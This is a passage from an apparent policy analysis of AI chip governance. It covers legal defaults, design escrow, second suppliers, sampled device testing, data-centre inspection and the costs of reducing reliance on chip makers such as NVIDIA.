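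That default would give the public some protection immediately, without the maker's help. It would still put pressure on the maker, because some customers would rather buy a rival's approved chips than have inspectors in the building.

A legislature could write such a default in a few pages, but the firms would lobby over its wording. They might also meet the deadline with a mechanism that barely worked, so the government would need its own way to test it.

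Governments could also offer rewards. Chandra and colleagues propose licensing the computing that AI agents use. They doubt that commercial companies would join such a scheme without an incentive, and propose a legal limit on the liability of companies that join. A similar offer might persuade chip makers, but it would itself exempt them from some liability, and people harmed by AI systems might receive less compensation.

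### Deposited designs and second suppliers

Escrow would help a government replace a firm that refused to continue. A chip maker would deposit its source code, the tools that turn the code into firmware, and the chip's design files with a trusted third party. That party would hand them to the authorizing body if the maker went bankrupt, stopped repairing its chips or defied a lawful order. The deposit might be incomplete or out of date, so outside engineers would have to build the firmware from it regularly and confirm that the result matched what the maker was shipping.

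The deposited code would be useless on existing chips without the signing key. The maker could deposit the key too, but anyone who stole it could sign malicious firmware for every chip that accepted it. It would be safer to design new chips to accept a second key for emergencies, which the authorizing body and several other parties could use only together. The body would still need engineers and a factory.

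A second supplier could start work sooner because its engineers would already know the job. If it cut the replacement time in the earlier bargaining example from four years to two, the chip maker would have to offer a better rule, so the second supplier would be worth almost 25 to the public even if it never sold anything. The government could support it by guaranteeing it a share of public orders.

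Replacements are realistic for guarantee processors, network cards and attestation software. A complete rival to NVIDIA's GPUs or TSMC's factories is much less realistic, because private competitors have already spent far more on building one than a regulator could.

How easily a supplier can be replaced also depends on how the suppliers' products work together. Aarne and Petrie describe a device for two groups of countries that distrust each other. Each group supplies its own guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two processors give different answers. This would guard against a hidden backdoor in either processor, but it would make both suppliers indispensable. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a majority vote, which could keep the device working if one supplier withdrew its support.

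### Testing and inspection

Independent tests would show whether a maker had delivered what it promised. Aarne and Petrie propose picking one in every thousand finished devices at random, trying to break into it, and photographing its circuits to compare them with the approved design. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With only 100 altered devices, it would be about 10 percent.

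Sampling would therefore work best against cheating on the scale that a large training run requires. It would be a poor defence against a thief who needed only one altered device to copy a valuable AI model. The testers would also need the approved design, which they could get from escrow or from an open project.

Physical inspection requires no special mechanism in the chip, and Ansari rates it as ready to use now. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare serial numbers with a register, check seals and see how the machines are connected. The government can give them the right to enter, so the operator has little bargaining power, and the chip maker has even less. The maker's sales records would help build the register, but officials could check them against the buyers' records.

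Inspections would require a modest staff. If a body visited 500 large data centres four times a year, and each visit occupied four inspectors for a week, it would need 8,000 weeks of work a year, or about 175 full-time inspectors.

However, a developer could complete a 90-day training run between two of those visits. Aarne and Petrie suggest choosing devices for inspection at random and using tamper-resistant cameras between visits. Inspectors who found a violation could ask the government to cut off the power, a crude but effective substitute for a licence check. Inspectors would find it harder to work out what an authorized cluster was computing.

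### What the firms would still control

| Remedy | Control it would reduce | What firms could still influence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG | Rules, and the timing of later changes | Access to the GPU's memory; first installation | 2–4 years as an easy add-on, 3.7–7.9 built in, according to Petrie and Aarne |
| Open root of trust | Rules, because outsiders can check technical claims | Signing, the rest of the chip, manufacture | In laptops and data-centre chips now |
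| Split signing | Secret exemptions; timing of simple changes | Whether anyone writes a complex update | Simple method, but needs new chips |
| Public attestation service | Exemptions that depend on false results | Fingerprints of secret firmware; key records | Months, with the maker's help |
| One signature for all devices | Exemptions for single owners after sale | Which products carry the module | Needs new chips; Ansari rates similar schemes speculative |
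| Deadline with a default | Timing | Wording of the law; quality of the result | As soon as a legislature acts |
| Escrow | Timing, by speeding up replacement | Unwritten knowledge; manufacture | Deposits could start now; an emergency key needs new chips |
| Second supplier | Rules and timing | Parts that only one firm can make | Years, except for attestation software |
| Independent testing | Rules, by exposing a mechanism that does not work | Access to secret designs | Possible now for finished chips |
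| Physical inspection | Timing, because it can start without new chips | Accuracy of sales records | Ready now, according to Ansari |

The remedies would work better together. Split signing is of limited use without published or deposited code. Inspectors could protect the public while engineers built the guarantee processor. No technical remedy in the table would stop firms from seeking exemptions while officials decided which chips to cover. The body would need to publish its criteria and the companies' requests to address that.

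### Costs and new risks

Relying less on one firm would often mean more delay. If three parties reviewed a security fix one after another, and each took two weeks, attackers would have six weeks to exploit the flaw. Simultaneous reviews would cut this to two weeks, but a careful reviewer might want longer. An emergency procedure that required fewer signatures would be faster but also easier to abuse.

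The added parts could also fail. Ansari warns that a single guarantee processor would be a single point of failure. A false tamper alarm could permanently disable a working chip, so an operator with 100,000 chips and one false alarm per thousand chips each year would lose 100 chips a year. A fault in a firmware update could stop all the chips at once. Petrie and Aarne guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 or 2 percent in normal conditions, 5 percent if regulations required it, and perhaps 20 percent with support from top leaders.

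Firms would have good reason to resist escrow and detailed testing, because a leak of NVIDIA's complete designs would help its competitors and probably China's chip industry. A small, separate guarantee processor has an advantage here, because its makers could publish its design without revealing how the GPU works. It could also protect AI developers' secrets by reporting only that a training run stayed below a limit. Inspectors would see more than that, though they would not need to see any code or data.

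States may object more strongly than companies. Under a quorum, foreign governments could vote for a rule that slowed or stopped a country's data centres. Ansari expects many states to find such remote control unacceptable if one authority holds it, and nobody has worked out in detail how to share that control. Petrie and colleagues suggest a milder version in which chips would prove what they had done but would never stop. States would find this easier to accept, but they would have to punish violations by other means.

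Another compromise would guarantee every chip a basic level of service that no vote could take away. The guarantee would be convincing only if it were permanent, so nobody could force an owner to repair a flaw in it later. A state with its own advanced chip factories could also leave the system by making chips without a guarantee processor.
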